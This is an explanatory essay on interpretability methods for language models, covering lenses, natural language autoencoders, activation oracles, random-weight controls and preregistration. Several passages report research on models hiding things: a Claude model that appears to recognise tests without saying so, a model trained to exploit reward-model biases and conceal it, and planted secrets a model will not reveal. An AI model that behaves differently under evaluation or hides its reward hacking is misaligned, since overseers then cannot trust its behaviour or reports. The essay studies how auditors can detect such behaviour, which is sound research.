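In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report that the logit lens works reasonably well in late layers and worse in earlier ones. Their *Jacobian lens* adds a correction for each layer, based on how a small change in the activation affects the final layer at the same token and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. In the example, the correction swaps the two numbers, so the earlier activation reads "Paris". Even with this correction, readings from about the first third of the model are mostly uninterpretable.

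### Swapping one reading for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens's readings by changing the model's activations. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens gave "Soccer", which was also the model's answer. When they swapped the strengths of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the activations, the model answered "Rugby" instead. Across fourteen categories, such swaps moved the new word from outside the model's ten most likely answers into the top five in 88 per cent of trials.

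The researchers chose these directions for their effect on the output, so some success was to be expected. For a more demanding comparison, they recorded activations when the model was asked about a concept, then split each concept's direction into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it worked in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

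Readings are more informative when they show something the model is not about to say. In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number was in the prompt or the output, and the researchers knew beforehand which numbers a correct calculation would produce.

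The lens can also miss information that the model uses. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective and the model supplied one, but "adjective" was not among the top readings. When the model was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three points in the same passage. A word's absence from the readings is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

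The lens can only name concepts that fit in one token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores longer phrases from a list of candidates. One check keeps the list fixed and swaps in a different activation to test whether the ranking depends on the activation or only on the phrases.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed list of words. Its *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* predicts the original activation from that description alone.

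Training takes two stages. In the first, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asked what a language model reading them must be "thinking about". They trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. In the second stage, nobody supplies descriptions. The verbaliser earns a reward when the reconstructor rebuilds the activation closely, and pays a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The reconstructor learns to reduce the same error:

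error = average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations

variance explained = 1 − error ÷ (error from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the variance explained is 0.7. For three Claude models, it was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after the second.

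The researchers had therefore fixed the layer, the language, the style of description and the measure of success before looking at any activation they wanted to explain. The verbaliser generates the description itself afterwards. It applies one rule to every activation, but that rule consists of all of a language model's weights, so nobody can read it as they could read a cipher key. The verbaliser also samples its words partly at random, so one activation can receive several descriptions.

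### What the descriptions revealed

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the Russian reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This strongly supports the theme of the descriptions, because the search could have found none.

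The researchers also used descriptions to intervene on the model. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of the results were garbled.

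The model seemed to recognise tests without saying so, which was the finding most relevant to safety. For each transcript, the researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens and flagged the transcript if any referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

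Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it. They made test prompts more realistic, and they pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The share of flagged transcripts mostly changed as expected. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply that a state that tracked artificial wording or benchmark format would have changed in the same way. The checks show that the descriptions vary with some difference between tests and ordinary use, but "the model believes this is a test" is only one possible interpretation of that difference.

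### How often the descriptions were false

The descriptions contain many false claims about the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, 64 per cent of the claims for Opus 4.6 about the theme of the text were true, compared with 28 per cent of those that named an entity and 24 per cent of those that gave a detail. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout the second stage of training.

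Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method. Both the error rates and this advice are based on claims about the text, which anyone can check. An auditor wants claims about what the model is thinking, and those could be more reliable or less reliable than claims about the text. Anthropic nevertheless subtitled its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

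Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding true claims directly, using another language model to judge them. Doing this throughout training reduced false claims, but largely because the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme, the new description mentioned an event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Adding the reward only for the last 50 rounds of training made the claims more accurate with much less loss of detail.

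### Why a good rebuild can come from false words

A verbaliser could write "a text about whales" whenever the text is about tax, and a reconstructor could learn to turn this phrase into tax activations. The reconstruction could then be perfect even though every description was false, because training rewards the two models for accurate reconstruction whether or not the words have their usual meanings.

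Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the reconstructor was not relying on a code in the exact wording, spelling or word order. These tests would not expose the imagined verbaliser, though, because the reconstructor could still map "un texte sur les baleines" (a text about whales) to tax.

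The first stage of training works against such a code by starting both models on ordinary descriptions. In some early runs without that stage, the text became garbled while the rebuilding improved. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested what happens when the starting descriptions are wrong, by having Claude write deliberately false ones and then training an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in the usual way.

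| | Started on ordinary descriptions | Started on false descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after first stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after second stage | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true after second stage | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders eventually rebuilt activations about equally well, but one produced roughly ten times as many true claims as the other. In the ordinary version, better rebuilding was also associated with fewer true claims. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual training text, so the percentages may not apply to Claude.

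Claude's false descriptions may have worked because they were partly true. They nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that word reached 0.67. If so, the rest of the description could contain almost anything. Training did remove material that was merely useless. When the researchers ended every starting description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 rounds.

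Šekrst and Geld apply the same reasoning to claims about a state's role. A description might say that a state is active on words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstruction, in which case the second could be false without making the result worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had deleted single claims from descriptions and found that deleting a true one usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on the right topic worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The reconstruction therefore seems to depend on how close the description comes to the right activation, and truth seems to help only so far as it brings the description closer.

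Editing a description can test a claim about a state's role. In one experiment, the instructions implied that even numbers would be rewarded, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number when the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. Odd answers became more common, and the effect was larger than that of a random change to the activations. The edit did not simply promote the word "odd", so the state seems to affect the choice through the information it carries about the reward. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the setup and did not reproduce reliably on Anthropic's public service. Each such test also supports only the edited claim, not the rest of the description.

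Descriptions could be true and still contain little information about the particular model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Anurin, who found that several published autoencoders mostly summarise the text the model has processed. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions written by another model's verbaliser, though it lost roughly 20 to 60 per cent of the improvement from the second stage. This is further evidence against a private code, and it suggests that much of a description would fit any model processing the same text.

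### Asking questions about an activation

In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. For example, they told a model to act like a pirate, recorded its activations during a conversation, and trained a second model to answer questions about how the first one spoke. The instruction determined the right answer, so the second model's answers had to match a known fact, whereas an autoencoder's descriptions only have to help rebuild the activation.

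The drawback is that researchers can train on a question only if they know its answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one weakness of LatentQA is that what the answering model learns may not carry over to other kinds of activation. The model can also guess from the wording of the question. If it is asked whether the user is Russian, the wording may lead it to answer "yes", which can't explain a mention of Russian that nobody prompted. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering models, simple rewording changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points.

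In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models they called activation oracles on a wider mixture of about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about texts and the task of guessing the words before or after an activation. They then tested the oracles on secrets that other researchers had planted.

| Planted secret | Activation oracle | Best earlier interpretability method |
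|---|---|---|
| A word the model hints at but never says | 21% correct | 4% correct |
| A coded instruction the model follows but won't reveal | 59% correct | 52% correct |

Across four tasks of this kind, the oracles did at least as well as every earlier interpretability method, and on three they matched or beat the best method that used only the model's text. The secret words were fixed before the test and were absent from the prompts. The oracles had learned from the original model before anyone planted the secrets, so they could not have known the words already. The results are therefore good evidence that the activations carried the information. But an oracle that names the right word one time in five is of little use to someone who can't check its answer.

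Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a more elaborate secret. An earlier team had trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training. The team then taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, and some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the Oxford study. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help.

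In this case the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held knowledge of the study. It may have supplied the name from memory when an activation only hinted at the subject. A verbaliser trained on the original model would avoid this problem, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders reconstruct activations from lightly retrained versions of a model with little loss of accuracy. The choice of layer also mattered, as descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer often included particular biases but not the scoring systems behind them.

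### Facts about what a model would have done

Besides the planted-word test, which concerns what a model knows, Bazzani and Mossing built a test of why a model gave an answer. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, until the last question, where it marked a wrong one. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again. They concluded that the square had misled the model if it switched to the right answer, but not if it repeated the same wrong one. A language model then had to use the autoencoder's descriptions to tell the two cases apart.

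Scores on this test improved during the first 100 rounds of the second stage of training and then levelled off, although the rebuilding continued to get better. Giving the verbaliser activations from more layers and earlier tokens did not help either. On two other tests, one on methods for solving mathematics problems and one on when a book was written, scores fell with further training. Using the rebuilding error to decide when to stop training would therefore have produced less useful descriptions for those purposes.

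Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether editing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. An investigator who can edit the prompt and run the model again can test this more directly than by relying on a description.

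## The same methods applied to networks with random weights

A probe score, a feature label or a written description can look convincing even when nothing in the network matches it. Researchers can test how easily a method produces such results by applying it to something with nothing to find, as neuroscientists did in 2009 with a dead fish.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They then ran a standard analysis, which divides the scan into small blocks called voxels and tests whether the signal in each changed while the photographs were shown. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a significant change, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

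### How many false findings to expect

A voxel counted as significant if random noise would produce a change that large less than once in a thousand tests. Over 8,064 tests, noise alone would produce about eight such voxels on average. These voxels tend to cluster, because neighbouring voxels have similar signals and the software smooths the image, so a count of 16 is less surprising than it looks. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no significant voxels remained, even at a lenient threshold.

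All the major software packages offered a correction for multiple tests, but many researchers did not use it. In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues reviewed the brain-scan studies that five journals published in 2008 and found that 60 to 75 per cent had used the correction, depending on the journal.

The same arithmetic applies to neural networks. Suppose a researcher picks ten directions in each of a network's 13 layers and tests whether each direction is related to some property of the text. The researcher uses the common 5 per cent level, at which one test in twenty gives a false finding when there is nothing to find. If none of the directions is related to the property, the expected number of false findings is:

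130 tests × 0.05 = 6.5

If the tests are independent, the chance of getting no false findings is 0.95 to the power 130, or about 0.1 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Each direction must then pass a threshold of about 0.04 per cent, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5 per cent.

### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

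*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with a version of BERT whose weights had all been replaced with random numbers. The researchers gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. In each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in each sentence, then looked at the main directions in which these averages varied. Some of these directions correlated with sentiment at the 5 per cent significance level. They deliberately left out any correction for the number of tests, and did not expect the correlations to remain significant with one.

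They also trained a probe, which predicted sentiment better than guessing. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove this result, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. That information comes from the reviewers' choice of words, and the network only preserves it. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost always keeps different inputs distinct. A review containing "awful" therefore produces a different average from one containing "superb", and a probe can learn which patterns go with which label.

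The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. The researchers give the network new random weights, say 100 times, and train the same kind of probe on each version. They then calculate a p-value:

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (1 + all random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained network, p is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the 5 per cent level if none of them matches the trained network, since p is then 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048. A researcher who reports only the best layer should compare it with the best layer of each random network to avoid the problem of multiple tests.

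This comparison changed the results of three probe experiments.

- *Sentiment.* Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. The later layers came closest.
- *Parts of speech.* Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.
- *Locations of places.* Here the researchers used the model Pythia 160M and kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network. By the final layers, the trained network was ahead by far more than chance would explain.

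Individual words reveal the tone of many reviews, so a random network that preserves the words is hard to beat on the sentiment task, and BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. A fairer test of what BERT learned would use a property that a probe can't read from the words alone. Researchers also have to choose what to randomise. The experiment on places kept the trained embeddings, so it measured only what the later layers add. With the embeddings randomised as well, the comparison would have measured everything the model had learned.

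### Labels for the features of a random network

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, had already trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model with random weights. Many of its features were active on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible meanings for them. The language model had only one layer. Automatic label scores were clearly lower with random weights than with trained ones.

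Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
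- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- a control in which each token received fresh random numbers every time it occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation

A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. Heap and colleagues evaluated the labels with detection scoring and with *fuzzing*, which marks some of the tokens in each passage and has the language model predict from the label whether they are the ones that activated the feature.

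Neither score reliably separated the trained models from the random ones. For the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the control scored close to chance. The usual measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations were also broadly similar for trained and random models. The gap in label scores was wider for the smallest models, which fits the earlier one-layer result.

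One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to calculate how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on four different tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer as features came to depend less on particular words, while in the random models it stayed lower. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

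Some features respond to a single token regardless of meaning, which the label scores miss. Heap and colleagues print nine features from the random versions of the largest model, and each is active on only one token in the passages shown. One responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model labelled it as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. Another responds to "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. These words share no meaning, but anyone who knew the token could predict the feature's activity perfectly.

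### Structure that comes from the text

The similar scores don't necessarily mean that the autoencoder invents features. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network preserves structure that is already in its input. Suppose the activation for a piece of text is a sum of a few directions, for example 2 × "tennis" + 3 × "trainers". A layer that multiplies activations by a table of random weights, W, turns this into:

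W(2 × tennis + 3 × trainers) = 2 × W(tennis) + 3 × W(trainers)

The directions have changed, but the same two items are present in the same amounts, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them. This holds only approximately in real layers, because they also contain nonlinear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser than they were. They did not determine which effect explains the results for language models.

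On this account, the features of a random network are real features of the text, and it would be a mistake to credit them to training. This is a good defence of the autoencoder but not of the label scores, which researchers usually cite as evidence about the model. Heap and colleagues make a similarly limited claim. They argue that a high average label score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found learned features, but they don't deny that autoencoders find such features in trained models.

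Features for single tokens also occur in trained models. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) examined 3.5 million features in five models and found them concentrated at the very start of the network. This agrees with Heap and colleagues' finding that entropy rises across the layers of their trained models.

Meaningful structure may be unusually easy to find in a random network when the input is text. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. A rare word is sparse and already has a meaning, whereas the network has to compute a chess concept such as a fork from the positions of several pieces.

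### Later tests with random parts

Other measures separate trained networks from random ones more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) presents a way to look for features directly in a model's activations, without an autoencoder, and applies it to three models and to copies with random weights. None of the 175 features tested reached the pass mark in two of the random copies, and 11 did in the third. A search without labels found only one candidate feature across the three random copies, and it responded to an incoherent set that included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". The paper used only one random copy of each model, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on the particular random weights.

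*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two sets of autoencoders trained with the same recipe and data, one for the small model SmolLM2-135M and the other for a randomised copy of it. A geometric measure of unevenness in the learned dictionaries was higher for the trained model in all ten layers tested. This is evidence that the unevenness comes from the model rather than from training an autoencoder. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and it doesn't show what any feature means.

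In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, every feature kept a random direction, and training could change only which inputs activated it. In another, which inputs activated each feature depended on fixed random weights. In a third, the directions could move, but only up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points.

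| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading named concepts from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores are close, which fits Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that random directions in BERT have clear themes as often as neurons do. The comparison shows that the scores are too easy to achieve. It doesn't show that training an autoencoder is pointless, because the partly random autoencoders still learned something when training adjusted everything the researchers had not fixed.

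Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, some features were common and most were rare. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even when its list of features is mostly wrong. Researchers could not have shown this with a real model, because its true features are unknown.

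### Four ways for an interpretation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failures that researchers often treat as one. A random-weight control helps with only some of them.

| Failure | Example | What a random-weight control adds |
|---|---|---|
| *Estimation error:* the result reflects chance in the data, the random seed or the number of tests | Correlations with sentiment in a random BERT | It shows what scores the method gives without any learning |
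| *Misspecification:* even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | A linear probe of Pythia's embeddings leaves 55 per cent of the variation in location unexplained | Nothing, since a poor fit can still beat random networks |
| *Non-identifiability:* incompatible explanations fit equally well | The many perfect circuits in one XOR network | Nothing, if they all beat random networks |
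| *Mismatch:* the measurement doesn't support the claim | A probe reads sentiment, and the researcher says that the network learned to judge it | It tests whether training made a difference, but not whether the network uses the information |

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems and illustrates it with a very small network. The input is 0 or 1. Two internal neurons, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Deleting either one alone leaves every answer correct. A researcher looking for the smallest part that produces the correct answers will therefore find two candidates, A and B, and have no reason to prefer one over the other.

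Comparison with random networks can't distinguish "A does it" from "B does it", because most random networks would fail the task and both explanations would easily beat them. More data wouldn't help either, because both explanations predict the correct output for every possible input. Intervening on the neurons does help. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but "B does it" predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes "A does it" in the same way, so only the explanation that includes both neurons passes.

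It is obvious which interventions to try in a network this small, but finding the right ones in a large network is an unsolved problem. The paper recommends that, until someone finds them, researchers report every explanation that fits rather than only the one the software happens to return.

Sparse autoencoders can have the same problem. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that two autoencoders trained on the same model with different random seeds shared between 1.1 and 3.9 per cent of their features, far fewer than Paulo and Belrose found. The paper attributes this to large dictionaries, which can divide up the same activations in many equally good ways. Even if each list of features did much better than one from a random network, that would not make either the right one.

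### Registering the analysis first

Psychologists and medical researchers *preregister* their analysis plans, publishing or depositing them before they collect the data, to guard against choosing an analysis to suit the result. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a cognitive science paper, reports that its registered plan fixed the model to fit, the one quantity that would decide the hypothesis, the rule by which the hypothesis could fail, and the further checks, which could probe the result but not overturn a failure.

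Another safeguard is to hold back some data. Bennett and colleagues allow a looser threshold for choosing a region of the brain if the researcher then tests that region on separate data. Using the same data for both steps exaggerates the result, because when a region is chosen for its high correlation, part of that correlation is due to chance.

Some interpretability studies now preregister too. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) studied holonomy in the planes formed by pairs of autoencoder features in Google's Gemma. Holonomy is how much a direction has turned after it is carried around a closed loop. Before looking at the measurements, the researchers fixed their hypotheses, their analysis and how large an effect had to be to matter. The result was the opposite of what they had predicted. Without preregistration, readers might have suspected the researchers of looking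 for a surprising result, or the researchers might have been tempted to change the analysis until it agreed with their prediction.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), on how language models handle intermediate values in a calculation, labels every analysis. "Pre-registered" means the researchers fixed the thresholds before the run. Other labels mark pilot runs, exploratory work, and later analyses where the researchers wrote down how they would interpret the result before seeing it. One registered test found a gain of 6.4 percentage points, short of the required 8.25, and the paper reports it as unclear. The researchers could not score another because its basic check did no better than always giving the most common answer. Researchers who choose what to report after the run rarely include such results.

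A plan can also commit the researchers to changing their claim. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares autoencoder features with a random dictionary of the same size. Under a rule written beforehand, the paper could keep its title only if the trained features were significantly better in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. Registering a control in advance doesn't ensure that it is fair, and the random dictionary was an imperfect match. It had about the right number of active features on average, but 11 per cent of its features were never active on the sample used to set it up.

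Most of these records are dated entries in the researchers' own files. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which studies models' written reasoning rather than their internal states, used OSF, an independent registry. It reports that the researchers left a registered correction for multiple tests out of the analysis program, and that adding it later changed none of the verdicts.

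Even an independent registry gives weaker protection here than in medicine. Patients' results don't exist until a trial has run, but a researcher can privately run the whole analysis on an existing language model before registering the study. Testing the final claim on a model that becomes available only after registration would be more convincing.

### Exploring before testing

A researcher who doesn't yet know what a network represents has no hypothesis to register. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore exempts exploratory work from its demands, because such work is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them. Nobody proposed "mine" and "theirs" for the Othello network until linear probes for "black" and "white" had failed. Similarly, descriptions of Claude's activations gave researchers a hypothesis about its training data, which they then confirmed with a search.

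Strict tests at this stage could discard good ideas. Correcting for thousands of tests makes false findings rare but also hides weak effects that are real, and a false lead does little harm if somebody checks it later. Failed tests can also lead to new ideas. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* credits three of its most useful results to claims that missed a threshold set in advance, because a clear failure forced the researchers to look for another explanation.

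The exemption is reasonable as long as the researchers present their findings as hypotheses. A random-weight control can still be useful while they explore, because some versions need only one extra run of the network and no new training. If a feature looks just as meaningful in the random copy, they can drop it before designing a full test.
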